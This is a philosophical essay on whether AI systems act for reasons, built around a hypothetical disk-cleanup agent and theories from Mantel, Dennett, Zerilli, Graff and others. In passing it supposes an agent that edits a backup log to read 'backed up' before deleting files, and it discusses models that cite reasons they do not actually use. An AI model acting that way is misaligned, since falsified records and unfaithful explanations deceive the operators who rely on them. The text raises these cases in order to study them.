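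Davidson required the causation to run "in the right way", but thought it hopeless, and even harmful, to try to say what the right way was. Keil defends this pessimism in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*. Other philosophers have tried anyway, some by requiring the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who meant to let go would open his hand differently if the rope were sticky, and would change what he did if he learned that a safety latch held the rope to his hips. The nervous climber would do neither. Harry Frankfurt argued that we should look at what guides a movement while it happens instead of what came before it. The looping agent fails both tests, since it would have run out of time even if the operator had sent a message halfway through saying that a copy existed.

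Both replies depend on what the agent would have done if things had been different. This makes it natural to start with dispositions.

### Mantel's three competences

Mantel (2017), in *Three cheers for dispositions*, considers Jill, who calls a doctor because Kate is injured. Mantel argues that Jill needs three kinds of disposition to act for that normative reason. An epistemic disposition gives her accurate beliefs about facts like Kate's injury. A motivational disposition moves her, given those beliefs, to do what the facts favour, and an executional disposition lets her do it. In her book, Mantel calls these dispositions competences and holds that someone acts for a normative reason when the action manifests all three.

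The nervous climber fails at the last stage. If he were exercising a competence to do what he was motivated to do, his grip would depend on what he was trying to achieve, but nerves would loosen it whatever his aim. Littlejohn, in another review of *Determined by Reasons*, leaves open whether this wholly solves the problem, because we must still say when an action manifests a disposition and when it merely coincides with one. But we already rely on that distinction for ordinary objects, so Mantel can reasonably borrow it. If a hammer taps a glass and the noise sets off a bomb that shatters it, the glass breaks, but not because it was fragile.

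The motivational part has to be quite specific, as two of Mantel's cases show. In the first, an earthquake has buried Bob under his house, and he can save his life only by screaming. He believes this, but the belief leads him to wonder whether his life is worth saving. That reminds him of a failed job interview, and he gets so angry that he screams. In the second, Anna gives Bill a present because it is his birthday, but only because Bill is generous on his birthday to people who bring him presents and she wants to borrow money for a bicycle. Anna takes the right fact into account and does what it favours, but she doesn't respond to what makes a birthday a reason for giving presents.

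An agent that avoids deleting folders without backups only to get better ratings from its operator would be like Anna. It would take the missing backup into account when choosing, so the missing backup would be a motivating reason of a sort. But the agent would presumably delete the folder if it expected nobody to notice.

Mantel's account also connects the action to the fact itself, whereas on Davidson's account the belief could come from anywhere, including a lucky guess. Cunningham, in *Susanne Mantel's Determined by Reasons*, explains Mantel's competences as "tracking competences". Such a competence reliably produces a state that matches some condition, and either the condition or a reliable indicator of it can trigger the competence. A disk agent that always assumed there was no backup would sometimes be right, but it wouldn't be tracking whether a backup existed.

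Mantel takes the motivating reason to be the content of a belief that corresponds to the fact, rather than the fact itself. She argues that we can think of one fact in several ways. Agnes might pour a liquid into a pot because it is water but hesitate if someone told her that it was H<sub>2</sub>O. Similarly, a disk agent might spare a folder when it represents the folder as "Dana's thesis" but delete it when it represents it only as a path on the disk.

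Cunningham objects that Mantel's competences are too easily triggered. Cassidy is ashamed of breaking promises, and now represses her belief that she has made a promise. Her analyst has told her that her right eye twitches whenever she represses such a belief. One day she feels the twitch, finds a lunch date in her diary, works out that she must believe she promised to go, and goes. Because the twitch reliably indicates the belief, Mantel's account lets us say that Cassidy responds to her promise. Cunningham doubts this, since Cassidy can't use the repressed belief in her reasoning. He would require the belief itself to trigger the motivation, which would turn Mantel's theory back into a causal one. That seems a minor drawback when we are judging machines. Under this requirement, a record of the missing backup somewhere in the system isn't enough unless the agent can use it in planning.

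Another objection is that people sometimes act for a reason just once. Field imagines someone who walks past a homeless man every day until, one day, the sad look in the man's eyes makes him see a reason to give him money. *Determined by Reasons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, raises the same objection, questioning why such a person must have had a disposition all along. The objection is fair for people, but a language model's output usually involves some random choice, so one refusal in a thousand otherwise identical runs is much weaker evidence of insight than of chance.

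The same review objects that Mantel's disposition explains little because it is so close to the behaviour it is meant to explain. This objection is much weaker if we can divide the disposition into parts that can fail separately.

### Recognising a reason and reacting to it

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza made one such division in their theory of moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, begin from the idea that a responsible agent acts from a mechanism that responds to reasons. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, separates the ability to recognise reasons from the ability to choose in accordance with them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the two conditions, both of which hold fixed the kind of mechanism that produced the action:

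- A mechanism is *regularly receptive* if there are possible scenarios in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and recognises it, and these scenarios form an understandable pattern.
- A mechanism is *weakly reactive* if there is at least one such scenario in which the agent recognises the reason and does otherwise because of it.

Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50. If you would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, you are somewhat receptive to reasons. But if you would not have recognised a price of $6 million as a sufficient reason, the pattern makes no sense. A disk agent that spared unprotected folders of 40 and 60 gigabytes but deleted those of 50 would be just as puzzling.

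Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism to react to a reason in only one scenario, because they think that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to all of them. Many commentators reject this, and it is especially doubtful for software. An agent might write in its notes that it ought to copy a folder before deleting it, then delete it without making a copy because its training has disposed it too strongly to finish the task.

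Todd and Tognazzini show that recognition can have gaps as well. Their character Tony recognises that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he can't recognise this about yours. His overall pattern of recognition seems to satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's theory, yet it seems unfair to blame him for slapping you, because he couldn't have seen the reason against it. One repair they consider is to require that the agent be receptive to the actual reason in the case. By that standard, the disk agent's good record with passwords and running programs doesn't show that it responds to missing backups.

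Holding the mechanism fixed also answers a worry about refusals that don't change the outcome. Fischer imagines a driver who steers to the right, unaware that a fault would have taken the car to the right whatever he did. He still guides the car, because the fault plays no part in what happens. Similarly, the disk agent can leave the folder alone because the folder has no backup, even if the operating system would have blocked the deletion. Fischer says that "mechanism" means roughly "way" and relies on intuition about clear cases. It is clear enough that a different model would be a different mechanism, but much less clear whether the same model with longer instructions would be.

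### Fragile glasses and skilled climbers

A glass also responds differently in different circumstances. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin has argued that our ability to choose on the basis of reasons differs only in complexity from the capacities of thermostats and computers, and from the fragility of a glass. Kasirzadeh and McGeer disagree in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*. Following Gilbert Ryle, they point out that an agent has to develop its abilities through practice and feedback, whereas a glass doesn't have to learn to be fragile.

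They also distinguish habits from skills. Someone with a habit, such as tying shoelaces, repeats a routine without much attention. A skilled mountaineer adapts to conditions that no routine covers and learns from each climb. For Ryle, a skilled person applies standards as well as satisfying them, noticing and correcting lapses.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer put a chess program that follows fixed rules in the same class as the glass, because it will never develop a new defence, however often one strategy beats it. They credit systems that learn by reinforcement (trial, error and reward) with something like the abilities of agents. They leave open whether the most adaptable of these systems respond to reasons, though they think it plausible that the difference is one of degree.

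How a system acquired an ability seems less important when we judge a single refusal. Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that a physical duplicate of a trained animal would have the animal's abilities without any practice, and that engineers can pass on a machine's skill by copying the machine. The copy would act on the same facts as the original. Their point about correction is more useful because it applies to what a system does now. Developers often leave a language model's connections fixed after release, but an agent built on the model can still revise its plan during a job and keep notes for the next one.

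### A checklist

These accounts suggest five conditions for acting on a fact. Each concerns what the same system, with the same instructions and tools, would do in other circumstances.

1. *The system picks up the fact in varied forms.* The disk agent should respond to the missing backup whether it learns of it from a log, a message from the operator or an attempt to restore a file. Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition from its robustness: a dog may sit very reliably, but only when it hears its master's voice. An agent that reacted only to the words "no backup" in one particular file would be like that dog.
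2. *It responds to defeaters.* If a second copy turns up, or a script can regenerate the files in a minute, the missing backup should stop holding the agent back. A change that doesn't matter, such as a duller folder name, should have no effect.
3. *It chooses fitting means.* Depending on the circumstances, the agent might copy the files, ask the operator or look for space elsewhere. This condition excludes Bob, who would have screamed in anger even if his rescuers could only have heard him tapping on a pipe.
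4. *It weighs the fact against other considerations.* Suppose the disk is about to fill up and stop a hospital's booking system, and the folder holds only old screenshots. An agent that still won't consider deleting it is following a rigid rule about backups and giving no weight to anything else.
5. *It corrects itself.* If the agent discovers that it has started to delete the only copy of something, it should stop, try to recover what it can, and check more carefully before the next deletion.

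No system, human or artificial, will meet these conditions perfectly, and how many lapses to allow is a matter of judgement. The conditions don't require conscious deliberation. In *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, Schlosser gives the example of Sue, who jumps into a river to save a drowning child. She may have no time to consider the pros and cons, but she clearly acts for a reason.

Schlosser starts from the idea that to take something as a reason is to be disposed to offer it when asked for a justification. The list omits this condition because a language model could meet it too easily. Schlosser notes that a person may cite a consideration to others, knowing it is socially acceptable, and never use it in deciding what to do. Developers can also train a model to cite considerations that it doesn't use in deciding what to do.

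The saboteur's agent, which destroys whatever nobody can restore, could meet all five conditions. It might look for backups in many ways, stop targeting a folder once it finds a copy elsewhere, and choose its methods with care. The conditions therefore identify motivating reasons, good or bad. Mantel's account is narrower, because it requires a competence to do what the fact really favours. The Notre Dame review argues that this difference does not belong in a theory of action. If Paul is hungry, one person may feed him for that reason, and another may, for the same reason, eat a sandwich in front of him to make him suffer. It seems right to say that both agents act because the backup is missing, and to assess separately what they do.

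### A thermostat, a chess engine and a language-model agent

The table applies the conditions to three systems, each with a fact that might be its reason for acting.

| Condition | Thermostat (the room is cold) | Chess engine (its queen is under attack) | Language-model agent (the folder has no backup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied forms | No; it reacts only to the temperature at its sensor | Yes, in countless positions, but only on the board | It can, through logs, messages and failed commands |
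| Defeaters | No; it will heat an empty house with the windows open | Yes; it can ignore an attacker that has no legal way to capture | It can, though irrelevant wording may also sway it |
| Fitting means | No; it has one switch | Yes; it can move the queen, block the attack or capture the attacker | Yes; it can copy the files, ask or look elsewhere |
| Weighing | No | Yes; it will give up the queen for checkmate | It can, but perhaps not consistently |
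| Self-correction | Only by switching off as the room warms | Within its search for a move; an engine with fixed rules won't learn from a defeat | Within a job, and between jobs if it keeps notes |

The thermostat is an easy case. The chess engine does surprisingly well on the checklist, although Kasirzadeh and McGeer would class it with a glass if its rules are fixed. Their classification depends on whether the program learns, whereas four of the five conditions concern how its moves vary with the position. By the checklist, the attack on the queen is the engine's reason for moving it, at least in a thin sense that applies only to chess. Some readers will conclude that the checklist is too weak, since it is hard to believe that the engine wants anything.

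Whether a language-model agent meets the conditions depends on the agent, so each one would need testing. Kasirzadeh and McGeer warn that simpler learning systems can fail when conditions differ slightly from those in training, often where a person would have no trouble. A few sensible refusals would therefore be weaker evidence that a machine has the required dispositions than that a human colleague does.

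### Are these dispositions enough for belief and desire?

The chess engine may satisfy the checklist without having any beliefs or desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini survey theories of belief and desire, and on some of these a system needs only the right dispositions to have either. They distinguish dispositions to behave, "cognitive" dispositions to enter other mental states, and dispositions to have conscious experiences. Behaviourists rely only on dispositions to behave, a position that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set aside as unpopular. What they call narrow dispositionalism adds the cognitive dispositions but not the dispositions to have conscious experiences.

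Their main example is an agent in Smallville, a simulated town. Its designers gave the agent the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. This behaviour fits a desire for a successful party, as Stalnaker defines desire. The Smallville agents also consult their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new, and some philosophers think that directing attention is part of the role of desire. A disk agent with a similar cognitive disposition would start noticing free space on other drives after finding no backup.

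Other philosophers include conscious experience in their definitions of belief or desire. On Eric Schwitzgebel's account, a system with the right behaviour and thinking but no conscious experience would be a borderline case of a believer. On the hedonic theory, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so, which means that a system that felt nothing would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could want to act out of duty without taking pleasure in it. They add that we could know that advanced aliens had beliefs and desires while we were still unsure whether they were conscious. The duty example is a good objection to the hedonic theory. The alien example is less decisive, because someone might credit the aliens with beliefs only on the assumption that they were probably conscious.

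The case is easier to make for the Smallville agent than for the disk agent, because the Smallville agent's designers wrote its goal in English. If the disk agent's caution comes only from training, its dispositions alone must be enough. Narrow dispositionalists accept this, since they require no particular internal structure. They can even credit a simple reinforcement learner with beliefs if it responds to changes around it in ways that serve its goals. They could credit a chess engine with beliefs on the same grounds, so they would have no reason to find the checklist too weak.

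Schlosser raises a different doubt, which is that people can have a desire and a matching belief without taking anything as a reason. George, for example, sometimes has racist thoughts about what to do, but dismisses them because they conflict with his values. This is a weak objection to the checklist, because if George's racist thoughts never affect what he does, he fails the conditions for acting on them, however often he has them.

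### Degrees of agency

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, rates systems on five dimensions instead of giving a single verdict. The dimensions are the degree to which a system is goal-directed, autonomous (able to start and learn its own behaviour), efficacious (able to affect the world without help), good at planning, and intentional (able to act for reasons). On this account, a chatbot that only writes text has little or no efficacy, while an agent that can erase a disk has a lot.

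Dung's minimal sense of having a goal is close to Dennett's. A chess engine has the goal of capturing the queen if crediting it with that goal helps us predict or understand its moves. A pocket calculator doesn't have the goal of getting sums right, because crediting it with that goal adds nothing to our understanding of it.

A higher level of goal-directedness requires the system to represent how good outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and to choose accordingly. A system under what Dung calls habitual control has learned only that certain actions tend to work well in certain situations. The disk agent might have learned that skipping unprotected folders works well, or it might work out that a deletion would destroy the files and that this would be bad. If the operator then mentions that the files are worthless, an agent that works out the consequences should be able to choose differently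 at once, while one acting from habit may need retraining.

Patrick Butlin argues that more sophisticated reinforcement learners act for reasons, because they represent facts that, given their goals, favour their actions. Dung thinks this shows only that they are strongly goal-directed. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, endorsing or rejecting them. He leaves open whether these conditions are necessary.

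Requiring a system to reflect on its reasons would be demanding. Butterfill, in *Two kinds of purposive action*, describes someone who sees the last bus about to leave and starts to run. There are good reasons to run, and the person wouldn't be running without them, but may have no idea whether the point is to reach the bus in time or to catch the driver's eye. Butterfill calls such actions "information-based but unreflective". He reserves "acting for reasons" for cases in which people are aware of their reasons and act partly because of that awareness. A system that meets the checklist does at least as much as the runner. Whether we call this acting for a reason is partly a choice of words, but a judge who requires reflection from a system should also require it from people.

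### When the log is wrong

The disk agent's only evidence of the missing backup is a log, which may be wrong. This alone doesn't show that its reason is only ever the log entry and never the fact, because by the same argument people would respond only to the light that reaches their eyes. We need a way to tell an agent that uses the log to find out about backups from one that merely reacts to the log.

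Butterfill describes two theories that could help decide which fact someone acts on. For example, if Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up, they might work because she likes lilies or because she likes getting any flowers. "Mentalists" think Ashwin's reason depends on the content of his state of mind, such as a belief that Sarah likes lilies. "Teleologists" think it depends on the function of his action. For them, Sarah's liking lilies is his reason if that is the condition under which his action normally achieves its purpose.

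A mentalist would need to know whether the disk agent has a belief about backups or only one about the log. A teleologist who looks to past successes would need to know how the agent came to behave as it does. If its refusals succeeded in training because they saved files that had no copy, the missing backup is its reason. But suppose the developers rewarded it for skipping every folder that the log listed as unprotected, and never checked the backups. Then its past successes depended on the log entry, and the entry is the better candidate for its reason.

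An agent's dispositions can separate these possibilities when the log is missing or wrong. If the log is missing, an agent concerned with backups should look for other evidence, and if it finds a copy that the log omits, it should conclude that the files are backed up. The clearest test is to give the agent permission both to make a backup and to edit the log. Only making a backup would protect the files, so an agent that instead changed the entry to "backed up" and then deleted the folder would show that the missing backup wasn't what had held it back.

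Now suppose the log is wrong and a good copy exists. The backup isn't missing, so its absence can't be the normative reason for which the agent acts. The agent can still have a motivating reason, which may be false, as Othello's was. Field suggests that on Mantel's account the agent could even be exercising its competence, since it responds sensibly to misleading evidence. The operator should then fix the log and leave the agent unchanged. The fact that the log listed no backup was also a good reason for the agent to ask before deleting anything.

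The log can also be right by accident. Imagine that the backup service stopped reporting in March, and that the log has shown "no backup" for every folder since then. The large folder really has no backup, and the agent leaves it alone. It has a true belief and does the right thing, but the log no longer indicates anything about backups, so on Mantel's account the agent isn't responding to the fact. It would have refused, for the same motivating reason, to delete a folder with three good copies.

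## Interpreting a system's behaviour as done for reasons

An operator who sees the disk agent leave the large folder alone is more likely to think it did so because it wants to keep the files safe and believes that no copy exists than to test its dispositions one by one. On the interpretive account, this explanation is true if it belongs to the interpretation that makes the best rational sense of everything the agent does.

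### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this account. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022) sets out Dennett's three ways of predicting what a thing will do and applies them to machine learning. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's material. From the design stance, we ignore the material and ask what the parts do, as when someone uses a diagram to predict how a chainsaw will behave. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it believes and wants, and predict that it will act accordingly.

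Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. In principle we could predict its next move by calculating the flow of electrons through its circuits, or by following millions of lines of code, but either would take enormous work. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position. We can then rank its 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst and expect it to play one of the top four. The prediction will sometimes fail, but it is very good for the effort involved.

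For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", and he calls any such system an intentional system. An alarm clock is simple enough to predict from the design stance, so crediting it with a desire to wake people up adds little. The disk agent is a better candidate. Someone who assumes that it wants to free space without losing the operator's data can predict that it will clear the caches first, look for a copy before it deletes anything unusual, and ask if it finds none. The standard is fairly easy to meet, though, since Dennett has also applied the intentional stance to clams and thermostats.

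### How an interpretation differs from a list of dispositions

Behavioural and interpretive accounts both start from what a system does. A behavioural account lists dispositions separately, such as sparing unprotected folders and asking about unfamiliar ones. An interpretive account assigns beliefs and desires together, because neither predicts anything by itself. Zerilli points out that we can't tell what someone will do next just from their belief that certain attributes go with reoffending. We also need to know that the person sits on a parole board and wants to assess prisoners fairly. Similarly, a belief that the folder has no backup leads the disk agent to spare it and the saboteur's agent to delete it.

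Zerilli puts the point in terms borrowed from reinforcement learning. An agent that is deciding what to do has to solve

> *f*(objective, environment) = policy

where the policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action. Someone who is trying to explain what the agent did has to solve the inverse problem:

> *f*<sup>−1</sup>(policy) = objective, environment

The observer has to infer both the agent's objective and its view of its environment from its behaviour, so changing the assumed objective may require changing the assumed view. Suppose the disk agent deletes an unprotected folder of photographs. The observer could conclude that it doesn't care about the operator's files after all, or that it mistook the photographs for thumbnails that a program can regenerate. If the agent tries to recover the photographs as soon as it learns what they were, the second interpretation is more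 plausible.

Assuming that an agent is rational limits which interpretations fit its actions. If an agent could pursue any desire by any means, however foolish, every interpretation would fit every action. The assumption also lets us apply an interpretation to new cases. A list of how the agent has handled folders doesn't cover a customer database. But if the agent aims to protect data that nobody could restore, we can predict that it will be just as careful with the database. A defender of the behavioural account can fairly reply that the agent already has dispositions towards databases, whether or not anyone has listed them, but the interpretation still gives us a way to work out what they are.

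### Reasons that nobody represents

Dennett also held that there were reasons for behaviour long before any creature could represent a reason. He called them "free-floating rationales". A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of its host's nest for a good reason: the foster parents will then bring all their food to the cuckoo. Natural selection favoured the behaviour because of that benefit, though the chick doesn't know about it and nobody designed the chick with it in mind.

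Training could produce the same thing in software. Suppose developers reward a disk-cleanup agent whenever it frees space without losing data, and never mention backups. Deleting folders that have no backup loses data, so the agent gradually stops deleting them. The lack of a backup then helps explain why the agent's caution was useful and why training preserved it, even if the agent reacts only to some outward sign, such as an odd folder name.

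A free-floating rationale explains behaviour by what the behaviour is good for, so it is more than a cause. But the cuckoo doesn't act in the light of the extra food, so the food isn't its motivating reason. Dennett thought that understanding comes in degrees, with no sharp line between the cuckoo and a person. Even if he is right, an operator who finds such a rationale has mainly learned about the agent's training. The operator still doesn't know whether the agent would act differently if the folder had a backup and the same odd name.

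### Language models as believers

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply the interpretive account to language models. They stress that, on this account, a belief doesn't need its own neuron or any other particular inner counterpart, and a system doesn't have to be intelligent or conscious to have beliefs.

Lederman and Mahowald take a rival explanation seriously. It builds on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that language models are a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press, that transmits what people have already written. On their version, which they call bibliotechnism, a model's text has meaning only because the text in its training data did. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a broken photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make it.

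The view can also cover new sentences. A program that replaces names in sentences at random might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The result is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it is meaningful because the program preserves the grammar of a sentence that a person wrote. A bibliotechnist could say the same about the disk agent's message that it kept a folder because there was no backup. The message would recombine what careful engineers have written and express no belief of the agent's own.

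New names are harder to explain in this way. The disk agent might move some doubtful files into a new folder called "limbo-3" and later tell the operator what limbo-3 contains. Nobody in the training data used that name for that folder, so the name can't have inherited its reference from them. If the agent intended the name to refer to the folder, the reference is easy to explain. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that if the interpretive account is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. This evidence doesn't establish that the missing backup was a reason for the agent, because an agent could intend a name to refer to a folder without caring whether anyone could restore what was in it.

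In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever described AI as "presumably lacking mental states", but in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) they argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands when someone asks for the capital of France, and use the connections between mental states to argue that it has the rest of a mind too. They aren't functionalists, but their reliance on observable behaviour brings them close to the interpretive account.

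They also identify two bad arguments against AI minds. One infers that a language model is *just* autocomplete from the fact that it is autocomplete. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. Likewise, the fact that the disk agent works by predicting text doesn't show that it has no reasons. But on Dennett's test, anyone who says it has reasons still has to show that attributing beliefs and desires to it helps predict what it does.

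The other bad argument is that poor performance is evidence that there is no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody doubts that they have thoughts. Cappelen and Dever are right about occasional mistakes, but an interpretive account can't ignore all mistakes, because it assumes that the system is somewhat rational. A single false belief may explain why the agent deleted the photographs, but the interpretation no longer explains anything if we have to add a new false belief for every deletion.

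List extends the approach to choice. To find out whether an AI system has free will, he proposes asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control what it does. A system could meet this test even if its algorithms are deterministic and its behaviour is predictable. The best explanation of the disk agent's refusal might well include options that it considered and rejected, such as copying the folder to another drive.

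Eva Schmidt is more cautious. Schmidt and Steffen (2025), in *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt*, discuss the philosopher Helen Steward's idea that human actions exercise "two-way powers". Someone at an open fridge can reach for the apple juice or not, whereas a fragile glass breaks when struck. Schmidt thinks current AI systems plausibly lack such powers. On List's approach, we would decide this by asking whether the best way to explain a system's behaviour is to attribute a choice to it, and the answer may differ between an image classifier and the disk agent.

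### The case for giving an AI system's reasons

Philosophers have argued about AI reasons mostly in connection with explainable AI, a field that tries to explain the outputs of systems too complex for people to follow. Zerilli's main example is a neural network that uses 80 facts about a prisoner to rate how likely they are to reoffend if released on parole. Zerilli suggests that we treat these facts as the network's beliefs about the prisoner, and the generalisations it has learned as its background beliefs. For example, it might have learned that anyone over 21 whose offence scores above 8 for seriousness is high risk. If we knew a few such generalisations, we could predict that it would rate a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 as low risk.

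Zerilli argues that an explanation is often good enough for judging whether a decision was justified if it has roughly the form of a belief-desire explanation and tracks the system's behaviour well enough to support predictions. Prediction alone wouldn't be enough, because an engineer could run an exact copy of the disk agent, learn precisely what the agent will do, and still not know why.

The explanation doesn't have to match the system's inner workings either. If a council bans tall buildings to protect local parks, we accept that explanation without examining the councillors' brains. Zerilli thinks we should normally apply the same standard to a machine that does a human job. To be explained this way, a machine needs only states that play the role of beliefs and desires in our interpretation of it.

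The weak point in Zerilli's case is attributing desires to the parole network. A chess computer pursues a win whatever its opponent does, and a thermostat brings the room back to the set temperature. The network only reproduces the kind of response it learned in training, so Zerilli admits that its goal comes close to doing whatever it does. He replies that we still need to know what the network is for to predict its output. That seems too little to show that the network has a desire, because the purpose belongs to the people who use it, and we already take a thing's purpose into account when we adopt the design stance.

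In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) reach a similar position from a concern about responsibility. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, thinks April is one of the three best applicants for a job, but a computer system leaves her out of its top three. Herbert can't tell whether the system left her out because of something he missed or because it is biased against Black women. If he knew its reasons, he could compare them with his own.

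Baum and colleagues want an explanation to specify what role each fact played. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system might treat the bribe as a reason against hiring April, as a defeater that cancels her Yale degree as a reason for hiring her, or as both. If Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended her had there been no bribe, he can't tell which role the bribe played. Similarly, the disk agent may keep a folder that has no backup because the missing backup counts against deletion, or because it cancels a general permission to delete old files.

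Baum and colleagues define a motivating reason functionally, as information that plays a certain role in determining a system's output, whether or not the system is aware of it. In a thin sense, a system reasons if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions when it has certain information. Where the real process is hidden or too complex, they suggest building a simpler model that gives nearly the same recommendations for similar inputs, and attributing reasons to that model. LIME, a popular explanation method, already builds such models and can show, for instance, that an image classifier labels an animal a wolf because there is snow in the picture. Even if the system has no reasoning process, they think we can explain it well enough by interpreting its systematic behaviour from outside.

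### Graff's dilemma

Their proposal uses dispositions to define reasons, and interpretation when the inner process is out of reach. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that neither will work. If a reason explanation describes an agent's causal or dispositional states, it is unclear how such states in a black-box model could ground the normative attitudes that motivating reasons involve, since an agent acting for a reason has to take something to favour what it does. If a reason explanation is instead an interpretation, it has to show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. That requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and an explainer who can accurately answer further normative questions about why the decision-maker did what it did.

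The first half of the dilemma is convincing for the parole network. Baum and colleagues count a prisoner's age as a motivating reason if it plays the right role in producing the score. But unless they say more about that role, smoke will also count as a smoke detector's motivating reason for sounding. The network turns an age into part of a number, and it is hard to see how this amounts to taking age to *favour* a high rating.

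A language-model agent may have far more than this, including the dispositions described in the previous section to respond to defeaters, choose fitting means and correct itself. If these aren't enough, Graff needs to explain what else is present when a person takes something as a reason. Many philosophers think that people take something as a reason by having certain dispositions, so a general doubt about dispositions would undermine human reasons too. Graff might answer that people's dispositions include reflecting on their reasons and holding themselves to those reasons. That would be a good reply, but the question would then be what a particular agent can do.

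The parole network also fits the demands on interpretation poorly. We can ask why it mattered that a prisoner was 19, and answer that younger prisoners reoffend more often. But if we then ask why that mattered to the network, we have no answer. A method like LIME can't answer even the first question, because it only highlights the features that made the most difference.

The questions have natural answers in the disk agent's case. The missing backup matters because deletion would destroy the files for good, and that matters because the operator may need them. The other drive was full, which is why the agent didn't copy the folder. The agent may not be the best judge of these answers' accuracy, since a model's stated justification can differ from what led to its choice. But Graff's condition applies to whoever provides the explanation, and that could be an engineer who has watched the agent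 for a month.

The agent's concerns may not be stable enough to support this interpretation. One sentence in its instructions might make it much like the saboteur's agent, and few people's concerns change so easily. An interpreter can deal with this by treating the model and its current instructions together as the agent. Even then, the agent's concerns might vary with the wording of a request, and an interpretation that holds for only one wording is a poor one. So Graff is right about classifiers and the methods designed to explain them, which are the article's subject, but the argument does not settle whether a language-model agent that behaves consistently acts for reasons.

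### Whether such explanations can be faithful

Zerilli can accept a highly idealised explanation as long as it predicts well. Schmidt, Kevin Baum and Timo Speith also want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they describe what really drives a system's outputs. Schmidt presented their argument that explanations in terms of a system's practical reasons can be faithful at Utrecht University's workshop *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* in March 2026. This conflicts directly with Graff's conclusion, but it didn't begin as a reply. *The Reasons of AI Systems* (Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, 2024) defended reason explanations more than a year before Graff's article appeared. Their argument starts from the claim that people rely on AI systems because the systems are useful.

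The 2022 paper suggests that a hiring system that recommends good candidates in a wide range of situations probably responds to facts that really favour hiring them, rather than just being lucky. Those facts are normative reasons. If they also lead to the system's recommendations, we can explain the recommendations by citing them.

The argument is weakest where it infers from a system's success that the system is responding to the right facts. Suppose that on one machine all the folders without backups happen to be larger than 30 gigabytes. A disk agent that skipped every folder over that size could protect the operator's data for years, but an explanation that cited the missing backups would be wrong. Success over a wider range of machines would make this kind of accident less likely, so the argument is stronger for systems that people have used successfully in many different conditions.

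*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) uses a very strict notion of faithfulness, on which a completely faithful explanation describes a system's whole behaviour and distinguishes it from every other system. The paper concludes that in many cases we should give up this requirement and explain only the parts of the behaviour that matter for the application. Schmidt and colleagues don't need anything so strict. "Because there was no backup" can be a true explanation of one refusal without explaining the rest of the agent's behaviour.

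But a simplified model can produce the same outputs as the system without showing what drives them. A model that used folder size and one that used backups would agree about every folder on the machine just described. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) takes the more direct approach of assigning reasons to individual neurons and checking the result by intervening on them. If this worked for an agent, it would be better evidence of what drives the outputs than any agreement between models.

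### Giving and asking for reasons

Zerilli's comparison with people overlooks self-regulation. According to *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, people who give a reason for a decision tend to regulate their later behaviour to match it, but AI explanation systems do not. A manager who claims to have rejected one applicant for lack of experience will feel some pressure to reject the next inexperienced applicant too. Even if the explanation was a poor account of what happened in the manager's brain, it becomes a better guide to the manager's later decisions.

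The philosopher Robert Brandom builds a theory on this feature of reasons. He treats making a claim or giving a reason as a move in a social game, in which the players keep track of each other's commitments and of what each is entitled to say. If the disk agent says that it kept the folder because there was no backup, it commits itself to treating other folders without a backup the same way unless there is a relevant difference. If the operator points out that the agent deleted such a folder ten minutes ago, the agent loses its entitlement to the reason until it explains the difference or admits a mistake.

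Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's theory to argue that an AI system belongs in our "space of reasons" as long as it can take part in this game, defending its own claims and challenging other people's. On this view, the extreme complexity of neural networks is no obstacle, which is plausible because we ask other people for reasons without examining their neurons.

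Muhammad (2026) is more sceptical. *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* takes one short answer from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet, on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and challenges it with two follow-up questions. The model changed its answer only superficially and didn't clearly take responsibility for what it withdrew. Two challenges to one answer can't tell us much about language models in general. Muhammad's standard is still useful, because a model can withdraw a claim and apologise gracefully without changing anything that follows from that claim.

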